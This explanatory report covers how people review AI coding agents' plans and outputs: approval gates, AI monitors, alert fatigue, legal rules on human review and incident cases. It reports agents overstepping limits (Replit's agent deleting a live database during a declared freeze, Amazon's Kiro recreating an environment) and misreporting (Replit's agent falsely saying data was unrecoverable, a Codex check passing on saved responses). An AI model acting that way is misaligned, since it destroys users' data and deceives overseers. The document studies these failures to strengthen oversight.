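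The resources needed for a rerun are a sensible first consideration when deciding where to focus review, along with the kind of error and what the reviewer knows. The design deserves most attention when the likely mistakes concern what people want, when the agent will do something irreversible, or when the diff will be too long to read properly. Reviewers should focus on the finished work when success depends on details that no plan would include, and when they can try it on a copy and discard it. Renaming a button needs only a glance at the result. Account deletion needs both reviews because it erases data permanently, and a single wrong number in the code can erase the wrong person's data.

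### Keeping the approval tied to the work

An approved design is useful in the second review only if the agent is still following it. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) needs the user's approval to begin, but it can have a new plan written if a test reveals a deeper problem or the scope of the task changes. If an agent acts on such a plan without asking again, the log will still contain the developer's approval, but for a design the agent no longer follows.

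Felder and colleagues recommend renewed approval when the scope, assumptions or evidence behind a plan changes. Asking for approval after every small departure would again produce so many prompts that people stop reading them, so a team needs a threshold. In Fagan's inspections, the team reinspected all the material if programmers had reworked more than 5% of it. A percentage suits agents' plans less well, because one new line about invoices can matter more than a rewritten settings page. The shop could instead require new approval whenever the agent wants to change what the feature does, what data it erases or who can use it.

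The other way to link the stages is to attach evidence to each claim about the finished work. Waypoint does this in a simple form. In the 16 builds that used it, the agents marked 161 criteria as complete and attached a record to each, such as a command and its output. They left another 49 open because these needed a person's judgement. A reviewer can check the records, but the agent being reviewed chose what to put in them.

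Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that the software could compare the agent's final message with the log and flag any claimed outcome that no logged action verified. For example, it would mark "all tests pass" as unsupported if the agent had never run the tests.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) goes further. It describes a program that extracts evidence directly from the code or the session log and links each piece to its source. The program groups the evidence into behaviours and then connects related ones. In code, a behaviour consists of a condition, an operation and its result; in a session, it consists of a request, an action and the agent's response. A separate AI model, the monitor, reads this material alongside the requirements and lists the decisions that a person should check, with links to the evidence.

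One of their tests, SilentSwap, resembles the shop's wrong-number error. The researchers made 500 changes to working software so that it no longer did what its documentation described but still passed all the existing tests. One program that was supposed to count only exact matches, for example, accepted answers with a similar meaning. Eight AI models looked for the changes with and without the organised evidence, and all eight were better at locating the altered code when they had it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score, for instance, rose from 0.46 to 0.67 out of 1. The models' scores for explaining what had changed rose by less than 0.05, so better links to the evidence did little to help them understand that evidence.

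Sun and colleagues also tested the monitors on 100 real sessions in which a user had objected to something the agent did, showing them only what had happened before the objection. Without the organised evidence, the best monitor pointed to at least one relevant piece in 55 sessions. With it, the best monitors did so in 61 but still missed the relevant evidence in the other 39.

When the researchers connected the method to Codex for five research tasks, the agent disclosed a serious problem in each task that it had not disclosed without the method. In one task, a check of an outside service had passed using saved responses, without the agent ever contacting the service. In another, a fallback procedure had changed how the experiment was randomised. The review caught this departure from the plan, and the agent restored the original procedure. Because the five cases were chosen, they show that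 the method can work but not how often it does.

AI models did the monitoring in these tests, so it is still unknown whether people would catch more errors with such a report. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiment gives a reason for caution, because green check marks with links to evidence didn't raise the catch rate. The method also starts from existing code or actions the agent took. It could lead a reviewer to the line with the wrong number, but not to the login token error, because no line deals with login tokens. To catch that error, someone has to delete a test account and then check a phone that is still signed in.

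## Cases of nominal sign-off and the legal tests of human review

When an approval gate fails in ordinary use, the public usually learns of it from a complaint, a news report or a lawsuit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of AI agents mishandling files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Users filed 205 of them as GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, forums, blogs and a database of security flaws.

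A report could have more than one cause, and the researchers found that the model contributed to 168 reports, the harness to 218 and the user's review to 105. In most of those 105, nobody reviewed the action. The agent's actions were approved automatically in 80, for instance because the user had turned on "YOLO mode", which skips all prompts. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. Six reports involved both problems.

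The uninformative prompts showed a command without its effect on the user's files. Approving a request to run a set-up script authorises whatever code the script contains, even though the request looks routine. In another example, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, and the prompt displayed a dense line of code that checked for the file, edited it and searched the result. The user could also choose not to be asked about that editing command again, which could allow later edits to other files without approval.

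Zhong and colleagues respond with a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. The user can review the actual changes instead of predicting them from a command. Agents using the system noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the agent mistook the harmful change for part of the task, so a person would still have had to spot it. The system can't undo an agent's having read a password, so the agent needs permission before it opens sensitive files.

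These reports are good evidence of how gates fail, but not of how often. Only 158 describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 point out a weakness that nobody had shown to cause damage. People also have little reason to file a report when an approval prompt works. To compare automatic with manual approval, researchers would need to know how many sessions of each kind ended without trouble.

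Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, found a similar limit in 163,487 Reddit posts about agents. After also surveying 73 experienced users, they concluded that such posts show the range of failures but don't reliably show how common each one is. The survey participants thought the most severe failures were also the hardest to notice. Users can't report damage they haven't noticed, which may explain why, in the file reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell when users noticed the harm, 83% had noticed it immediately.

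### Cigna's batch denials

In a few cases, the public record is detailed enough to examine who approved what. The best documented case involves much simpler software than an AI agent. For more than a decade, the American health insurer Cigna has checked bills for common tests and treatments using a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compares the procedure with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it medically necessary. Cigna pays if they match. Otherwise, a company doctor, called a medical director, signs off on the denial.

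In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in that time, which would take about 40 hours at the average pace. A former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to sign off on 50 denials. Former employees said the doctors signed in batches without seeing patient records. Alan Muney, who led the development of PxDx and defends it, also said no doctor or nurse reviewed these denials.

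Cigna disputes this account. It says in its public reply that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, that it automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that medical directors do review the mismatches. The patient's own doctor can appeal or resubmit the bill with a different diagnosis code. Cigna added in a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), that its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. It called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but didn't offer another.

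Whether that information was enough depends on what the doctor was supposed to decide. A doctor needs only the codes and the policy to confirm that the two don't match, but the software has already checked that. Deciding whether a particular patient needed the test can require the patient's file. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that a doctor had ordered for Nick van Terheyden, who had persistent bone pain. The test confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, but an outside doctor who reviewed van Terheyden's medical record found the test necessary, and Cigna paid.

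One reversal is weak evidence of the error rate, and Cigna would have learned of few other mistakes through appeals, because it expected only 5% of patients to appeal. If the former employees are right, the medical directors lacked epistemic access, the knowledge needed to recognise a bad denial, though they may have had full authority to overturn one.

Patients sued Cigna. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors used the system. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held that the plans' wording did not mean an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

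The court also let a claim proceed under a California law that allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to refuse a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. It reasoned that a doctor who spends an average of 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm.

At that stage, the court had to assume the patients' allegations were true, so it didn't find that Cigna's doctors worked this way. It dismissed the patients' claim to the unpaid benefits. It also barred three of the six patients from the remaining claims, because Cigna's unrebutted evidence indicated that PxDx hadn't handled their bills. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), two patients were still pursuing the case in August 2026, and both sides were still questioning witnesses.

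### Amazon's outages

In mid-December 2025, a system that lets Amazon's cloud customers examine their costs went down for 13 hours. In the Financial Times article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, Rosner-Uddin (2026) reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to the system. According to people familiar with the incident, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers operating them, and that the engineers hadn't required a second person's approval, though they normally would.

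Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured access role, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions. It had told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Neither account makes clear whether the engineer saw and approved the deletion.

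The two accounts conflict less than the dispute suggests. Access controls determine which changes an engineer, or an agent using the engineer's permissions, can make alone. If those permissions allowed the deletion without a colleague's agreement, the colleague had no causal power, because nobody asked them. Amazon says it has since required peer review for access to production systems, the systems customers use.

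A separate dispute concerns Amazon's shopping website, which had four serious incidents in one week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, another Financial Times article, reported that a briefing note required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal document had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents and that, according to CNBC, the reference to AI had disappeared before the meeting.

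In its March reply, Amazon said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. Amazon has therefore confirmed only one of these sign-off rules, the peer-review rule from the December case.

Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that in it an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer could have ignored the advice but apparently didn't know it was wrong. A senior engineer's sign-off would have helped only if the senior engineer knew the wiki was outdated or checked the advice against another source.

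### The Replit database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, whose service lets people create software by describing it. By his account, he had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent to do nothing more without his permission. The agent then deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he later did.

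Nobody approved the deletion, and Lemkin had no chance to examine it beforehand. He had only asked for an approval step, and the software could run the command without one. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, he lacked causal power when the command ran. More knowledge of databases or closer attention wouldn't have helped, because no approval prompt appeared.

The same weakness appears in the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied. In 56 of them, the model failed to follow an explicit instruction. Sometimes it ignored the instruction, and sometimes the software had removed the instruction from the model's context while condensing a long session. A rule that requires approval is therefore dependable only if the harness enforces it.

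Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones and was working on a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change code. The separation protects live data even when a user approves a bad command during development, so the data's safety depends much less on the user's attention.

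### What the law asks of a reviewer

Some laws on automated decisions require human review. Others impose duties when a machine makes the decision, but exempt decisions in which a person was really involved. The exemption gives companies a reason to add a person only on paper, so the law has to define what counts as involvement.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many systems for hiring, credit scoring and border control. An agent that ranks a web shop's job applicants would count as high-risk, but a coding agent that proposes a change to the shop's customer table normally would not. The company that supplies a high-risk system must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse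 that output, and stop the system.

Article 14 also requires the supplier to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, since people can know about the bias and still be subject to it. The article doesn't set a minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors, or require anyone to measure that rate. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Replit's failure would clearly fall short of Article 14 in a high-risk system, because the user couldn't stop the action. The law is harder to apply to a doctor who has a working "reject" button but only two seconds per case.

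The strictest rule in Article 14 covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, so many of the most serious uses could be exempt.

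If each person wrongly confirms 40% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 16%. Two people looking at the same blurred image are likely to make some of the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller. It would shrink further if each relied on the other to check carefully, which is why the word "separately" matters in the rule and would also matter in Amazon's peer review.

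Article 14 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The EU's data protection authorities say in their guidelines that the rule still applies if the human's involvement is only a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

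In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms. It argued that it supplied information and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. The referring German court had found that banks refused consumer loans to people with low scores in almost all cases.

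The court based its ruling on what determined the outcome rather than on who formally made the decision, much as Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal from real authority. But frequent agreement between the bank and the score doesn't necessarily mean the bank is rubber-stamping, because a careful loan officer would also follow a very accurate score nearly every time. Approval rates are ambiguous for the same reason. The ruling still makes sense as protection for applicants, who need an explanation from the company that calculated the score even if the bank reviews it carefully.

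California's privacy regulations define human involvement by what the reviewer can do and actually does. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant matters such as lending, housing, employment and health care. A decision counts as having human involvement only if the reviewer meets three requirements:

- The reviewer knows how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision.
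- The reviewer examines and analyses the output and any other relevant information.
- The reviewer has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

Businesses that already use such technology for these decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with duties such as notifying people and, in many cases, letting them opt out. A business whose reviewers meet the definition avoids those duties.

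If Cigna's doctors worked as the patients allege, they would fail the second requirement whatever their qualifications and authority. The definition therefore rules out signing off without analysis more clearly than Article 14 does. But the rule doesn't cover the reviewer's motives or specify how long an adequate analysis takes. A reviewer could also meet all three requirements and still miss most bad decisions, as many competent people did in the experiments on code and plans.

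### Whether sign-off rules do more harm than good

The legal and technology scholar Ben Green objects to human oversight policies because of that gap between meeting a rule and catching errors. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies require. The policies can therefore do harm. The promise of human review reassures the public, which makes it easier to adopt a faulty or controversial system, and agencies and suppliers can shift blame to the person who operates it.

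Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that people can oversee the algorithm in the way proposed, before adopting it. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and evidence. For an approval gate, this would mean measuring its catch rate before relying on it to make a risky agent acceptable.

Defenders of sign-off rules can reply that someone must be liable for the decision if a customer is harmed, and a court can't punish software. A doctor who could lose their licence may also refuse to sign something that a company would automate. The Cigna case offers some support for this reply. The court dismissed the claim that the plans owed the patients their benefits, while the claims that survived depended on a promise or a legal duty that a qualified person would decide. Without a requirement for human review, these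 patients would have had a weaker case.

The patients sued the company, not the doctors who signed. Someone must be liable, but that can be the organisation or a senior manager who controls the conditions of review. Under Sterz and colleagues' account of responsibility, a reviewer who couldn't have recognised the danger isn't morally responsible for missing it. Blaming that reviewer also does little to prevent the next mistake if someone else decides how many cases the reviewer gets each hour and what appears on the screen.

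## Trials of ways to keep reviewers attentive

Mitchell and colleagues propose more than twenty ways for the people who set the conditions of review to keep reviewers attentive, from planted errors to enforced breaks, but they ran no trials of their own. Much of the evidence on such methods comes from hospitals, airports and laboratory tasks, where the reviewer judges something simpler than an agent's design.

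### Fewer requests

Hospitals have long dealt with too many software warnings about the drugs doctors prescribe. A doctor who clicks past a warning is like a developer who approves a command, and one who accepts the warning is like a developer who refuses the command. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians click past 80% of warnings about drug interactions. Many of those decisions are sensible, but the share that was inappropriate ranged from 3% to over 90% across studies.

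Two explanations for this behaviour suggest different remedies. If people have too much to sort through at once, hospitals should send fewer warnings, but if people grow used to a warning over time, hospitals should change how it looks. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York.

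The records included about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower, so a rate of 20% would become 14%. It was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. But acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not generally decline over the following months. Ancker and colleagues therefore recommend cutting repeats. People do sometimes tire of a warning, though. In a study the paper cites, responses to a different alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

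The study compared different clinicians, and those who received more reminders may have had sicker patients or less relevant reminders. Accepting a reminder also isn't always right. For developers, the lesson is that asking the same question again is a poor use of reviewers' attention. An agent that has permission to run one set of tests in one folder shouldn't ask again before running those tests, but that permission shouldn't cover every Python program.

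Removing some warnings doesn't necessarily make people read the rest. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore that stopped showing moderate drug interaction warnings and kept the severe ones. The share of drug orders that triggered any warning fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, but staff still accepted only 7.4% of warnings, up from 5.3%.

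The acceptance rate could have risen without anyone paying more attention. Among orders with a single warning, staff accepted 398 of 19,217 interaction warnings before the change (2.1%) and 175 of 4,461 afterwards (3.9%). If they had always accepted 3.9% of the severe warnings and 1.5% of the moderate ones, removing the moderate ones would have produced these figures. Acceptance of warnings about duplicate prescriptions didn't change, and acceptance of allergy warnings fell slightly, so there was no sign that staff shifted the attention they had saved to other types of warning.

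Stronger evidence comes from a trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, which switched in random order to a system that warned only about high-risk drug combinations. The trial measured which drugs its 9,887 patients received rather than what doctors clicked. After statistical adjustment, patients received 12% fewer high-risk combinations. But four of the nine units had no interaction warnings before the switch, so some of the benefit may have come from adding useful warnings.

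Filtering may also remove some useful warnings. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese university hospital that removed two kinds of warning, which together had appeared about 13,000 times a month. Prescriptions of the drugs covered by one warning didn't increase. The other warning had appeared when a prescription contained seven or more drugs, and the share of such prescriptions rose by about half a percentage point. The researchers saw no resulting harm to patients, but they didn't measure whether doctors read the remaining warnings more carefully.

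Some coding teams filter requests in a similar way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies that use Claude Code. At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, an engineer built a program that sent each action to a small AI model. The model approved the routine 90% and sent anything sensitive to a person, until auto mode made the program unnecessary. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto still checks every action by hand when a session touches production systems, and a manager at Garner Health doesn't let the agent send messages to other people without asking. These are customer stories on Anthropic's website and include no catch rates.

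Such a filter should give reviewers less to read and reduce the prevalence effect by making bad actions less rare among those they see. If one action in 100 is bad and the filter approves 90 harmless ones, the reviewer sees ten actions, one of them bad. But filtering didn't raise the catch rate in Yan's short experiment, so it needs a longer trial with agents.

Hospitals have also tried software that learns which warnings each doctor ignores and stops showing them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review, reports that single-site studies have found this feasible. Using such software in the review of agents' designs would carry the risk that Salerno and colleagues describe, because it could treat a tired reviewer's habit as a preference.

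### Judging before seeing the agent's answer

Cognitive forcing functions are features that make people think before they accept a machine's answer. Some have people make their own decision before they see the machine's recommendation, to counter anchoring.

The best-known test used pictures of meals. The researchers analysed the answers of 199 online participants, who picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both and was wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they answered first and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. When the AI was wrong, the results for the first choice were:

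| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy people had lost by seeing the wrong suggestion. It made no difference to accuracy across all the questions (57%, compared with 56%), which suggests that people also turned down a few more good suggestions. At an approval gate, reviewers would catch more bad proposals but also reject more good ones, which is worthwhile only if bad proposals do enough harm. The three forcing designs didn't differ reliably, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

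Participants found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefit of forcing varied with how much people enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, those who enjoy it more got both choices right 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without. For the others, the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups improved about equally at picking the right ingredient. Those who enjoy effortful thinking more benefited at least as much as the others, but they liked forcing less than the others did.

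Later research has also tried partial explanations, which withhold some of the AI's reasoning so that people must work it out. Ghosh and colleagues cite evidence that these can reduce overreliance. This seems to conflict with Kaufman and colleagues' finding that programmers did worse with explanations that left out a condition, but those programmers may have had no reason to suspect a gap. An agent shouldn't take the evidence for partial explanations as permission to leave things out of its design.

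Writing a whole design before seeing the agent's would remove much of the point of using an agent, but the developer at the web shop could first spend three minutes listing what account deletion must do and must leave alone. If the list includes signed-in phones, the developer can check whether the design covers them, even if the agent has forgotten about login tokens. This is a reasonable extension of the meal experiment, but people in that experiment chose from short lists and didn't have to judge a page of connected decisions.

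### Questions before approval

A gate can also require the reviewer to answer a question about the proposal. Mitchell and colleagues suggest such questions for high-stakes moments, including "what assumption does this approval rest on?" Ghosh and colleagues tested a similar approach on AI-written plans, in the experiment whose two analyses contradict each other on accuracy.

In that experiment, people who had to identify an assumption were also more likely to change their rating of whether the work was ready than people who only clicked to continue, but the difference was no longer reliable after the researchers accounted for differences between participants and tasks. Participants had to examine only one step of the plan but examined several on average, so they didn't treat the question as a formality.

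In the separate interviews, the questions led people back to parts of the plan and source material they had skipped. One participant vaguely sensed that a draft might be wrong and, when asked about assumptions, noticed that a step relied on information the AI hadn't been given. Another said that imagining a failed step "interrupted my thought process". In the main experiment, people who answered both kinds of question gave the highest helpfulness ratings, but they were not reliably more accurate than the other groups. So a team shouldn't choose a question just because its reviewers say it helps.

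Participants had already read and rated the plan and the draft when the question appeared, so the experiment didn't test asking reviewers to form a judgment before reading. It didn't test comprehension either, because no answer counted as wrong. A comprehension check would ask the developer what happens to a customer's invoices and lock the approval button until the answer matched the design. The closest evidence Ghosh and colleagues cite comes from programming lessons, where students stayed more engaged if they had to explain their reasoning before receiving AI-written code.

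Even a good comprehension check would show only that the developer had understood the page. A developer who doesn't know that the accountant needs the invoices could correctly answer that the shop erases them and still approve the design. Questions generated from the design also can't cover anything it leaves out.

### Planted errors

Airports have used planted errors for many years. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. The software reveals that the item was fictitious if the screener reports it, and alerts the screener if they miss it.

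A team needs many planted errors to estimate the catch rate precisely. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the observed rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. A small team could pool its reviewers' results to learn about its review process, but would learn little about any one person.

Planting errors only occasionally may not keep people alert. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study missed many of the cancers that the researchers had added to their normal work.

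A more intensive method, short bursts of practice, has worked in the laboratory. Wolfe and co-authors reported in 2007 that it helped counter the prevalence effect where several other methods had failed. In each burst, targets were common and people learned after every image whether they had been right. When they returned to a long stretch with rare targets and no feedback, they remained readier to report a target. The practice reduced how much evidence they required but did not improve their ability to tell targets from non-targets, so it also led to more false alarms.

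A software team could copy this by practising for five minutes before a review session on ten short designs, half of which contain a fault. The closest evidence from agents' work comes from an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which people fixed more silent faults after seeing how their first three tasks had turned out. Everyone received that feedback, so there was no comparison group, and faults stayed common throughout. The effect of a visible failure may be brief, and if the effect of practice is equally brief, the team would have to repeat it often.

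Practice can also narrow what people look for. If the planted fault is always a command with no database name, developers will learn to check for database names and may look less closely at everything else. In the smartphone game about airport screening, players saw illegal items regularly and still missed most of the very rare ones. A team should therefore vary the faults and base them on mistakes that recently got past its reviewers. Some faults should be omissions, such as a sound design with the line about login tokens deleted.

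A team that plants a fault in a design during live work must tell the reviewer as soon as the reviewer decides, before the agent starts building. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a fault could be given a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that an employer could use the data to judge performance, and that people may start trying to score well on the measure instead of serving its purpose.

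### Second reviewers, rotation and breaks

A large trial in breast screening tested when to use a second reviewer. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every X-ray. Swedish researchers randomly assigned more than 80,000 women to this standard method or to one in which AI scored each X-ray for risk. Two radiologists read the riskiest X-rays, with suspicious areas marked, and one read the rest. According to the first results, published in 2023, radiologists using the AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under the standard method, and did 44% fewer readings.

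The trial can't separate the effect of the AI's marks from the effect of deciding which cases need two readers. Still, it supports using second reviewers selectively, as Mitchell and colleagues propose for agents' consequential actions. The web shop could ask the accountant to be the second reviewer for a design that erases customer data, and have just one developer review a renamed button.

A second reviewer adds little if both people miss the same things. Anthropic's testers, for example, missed nearly all the dangerous commands that the classifier had allowed. The accountant is better placed than another developer to find the invoice error, because the accountant knows something the first reviewer may not. The shop needs a second programmer to catch the query that erases the wrong customer's address.

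Rotation and breaks are meant to reduce tiredness, which may affect a second reviewer too. EU aviation rules normally limit a screener to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray viewing, followed by at least ten minutes of other work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest similar breaks for people who oversee agents, and rotation between tasks or between working with and without AI. They do not report a trial of these measures with people reviewing agents' proposals.

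Rotation is also harder with designs than with bags. A new screener can judge the next bag without knowing about the last one, but a new reviewer has to learn what the shop wants and what the agent has already done. This handover takes time and could introduce mistakes. A trial would have to count both, and compare rotation with giving the original reviewer a rest. Mitchell and colleagues point out that breaks, rotation and planted errors have the advantage of not depending on tired people to notice that they are tired.

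### AI critics

A team can also have another AI model point out faults to the reviewer. OpenAI researchers reported in 2022 that people found about 50% more flaws in written summaries when they could read a model's criticisms. In 2024, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise computer code, partly using bugs that people had inserted. The critic caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code. People working with it wrote more complete reviews than people working alone, and reported fewer imaginary problems than the critic did alone.

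These critics are much weaker than current models, which should find more real faults. But the trials measured how many faults people found when that was their only task. A developer who wants to release an account deletion feature on Friday may stop reading the design once the critic reports no serious faults.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two mistakes people make with automated aids. They follow wrong advice, and they miss problems the aid didn't flag. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 40% of bad designs. A critic flags 60% of the bad designs, and the reviewer acts on nine in ten of those flags. If the reviewer still catches 40% of the bad designs the critic misses, the combined catch rate is 70% (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4). If the reviewer checks only flagged designs, the rate is 54%, still better than working alone. But if the critic flags only 35% of bad designs, a reviewer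 who checks only those flagged catches about 32%, which is worse than working alone.

False alarms can use up the attention that the critic was meant to save. If 3% of designs are bad, and the critic flags 60% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones, then about 12 designs in every 100 are flagged, and about ten of those are good. A reviewer who sees that five in six flags are wrong may start clicking past them, as doctors do with drug warnings.

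A more accurate critic helps, but people may still use it poorly. In Chen and colleagues' study, participants sometimes misjudged a robot's plan even after an explanation had told them whether it was right. Evidence for each flag should help if it is easy to check. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced overreliance when checking the AI's answer took much less effort than doing the task alone. For example, a test with two customers that shows a query erasing the wrong address is more useful than a warning that it may do so.

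An AI critic may rely too heavily on another tool. *Trusting the Tool* examines this in models that use a scanning program to audit code for security holes. Its remedies include having the model commit to a judgement before it sees the scanner's result, the same idea as having a person answer first. For the account-deletion feature, before opening the critic's report, the developer could likewise write down which tests to run.

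### A routine for the account-deletion task

Before opening the agent's design, the developer spends three minutes writing a list: invoices stay, customers have thirty days to return, the payment company must be told, and signed-in phones must lose access. The design has the shop erase the order history and doesn't mention phones, so the developer rejects it in two sentences. The accountant then reads the lines about data in the revised version, and the developer names the assumption behind its riskiest step before approving the design.

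While the agent builds the feature, a classifier handles routine commands. The developer sees only commands that touch live data, each shown with the name of the database and what the command would do. When the diff arrives, the developer first writes down the tests that matter, then reads an AI critic's report and looks at the lines it flags. Finally, the developer deletes a test account on a copy of the shop with several customers, then checks the other customers' addresses and a phone that was signed in beforehand.

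| Step | Trial support |
|---|---|
| Write a list before reading the design | Indirect: judging first reduced overreliance in the meal experiment |
| Have the accountant read the lines about data | Indirect: selective second reading worked in breast screening, combined with AI marks |
| Name an assumption before approving | Unclear: tested on AI-written plans, with contradictory results |
| Send only sensitive commands to the developer | Mixed: fewer harmful drug combinations in the Dutch trial, but no gain in Yan's short experiment with a simulated assistant |
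| Show full details and consequences | Direct: Hossain and colleagues' volunteers caught more unsafe agent requests |
| Read an AI critic's report | Partial: critics helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but those trials didn't test 900-line diffs |
| Choose the tests before reading the report | Indirect: the meal experiment again |
| Try the feature on a copy | No trial of this step as a remedy, but these checks would reveal the wrong-number and login-token errors |

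The shop would also hold a short practice session with planted faults every few weeks. The evidence for this practice comes from laboratory search tasks, not from design reviews. The whole routine is worth the time for a feature that permanently erases customer data. For a smaller job, the developer could keep just the list and the trial run on a copy, because together they can reveal something that both the agent and its critic forgot.
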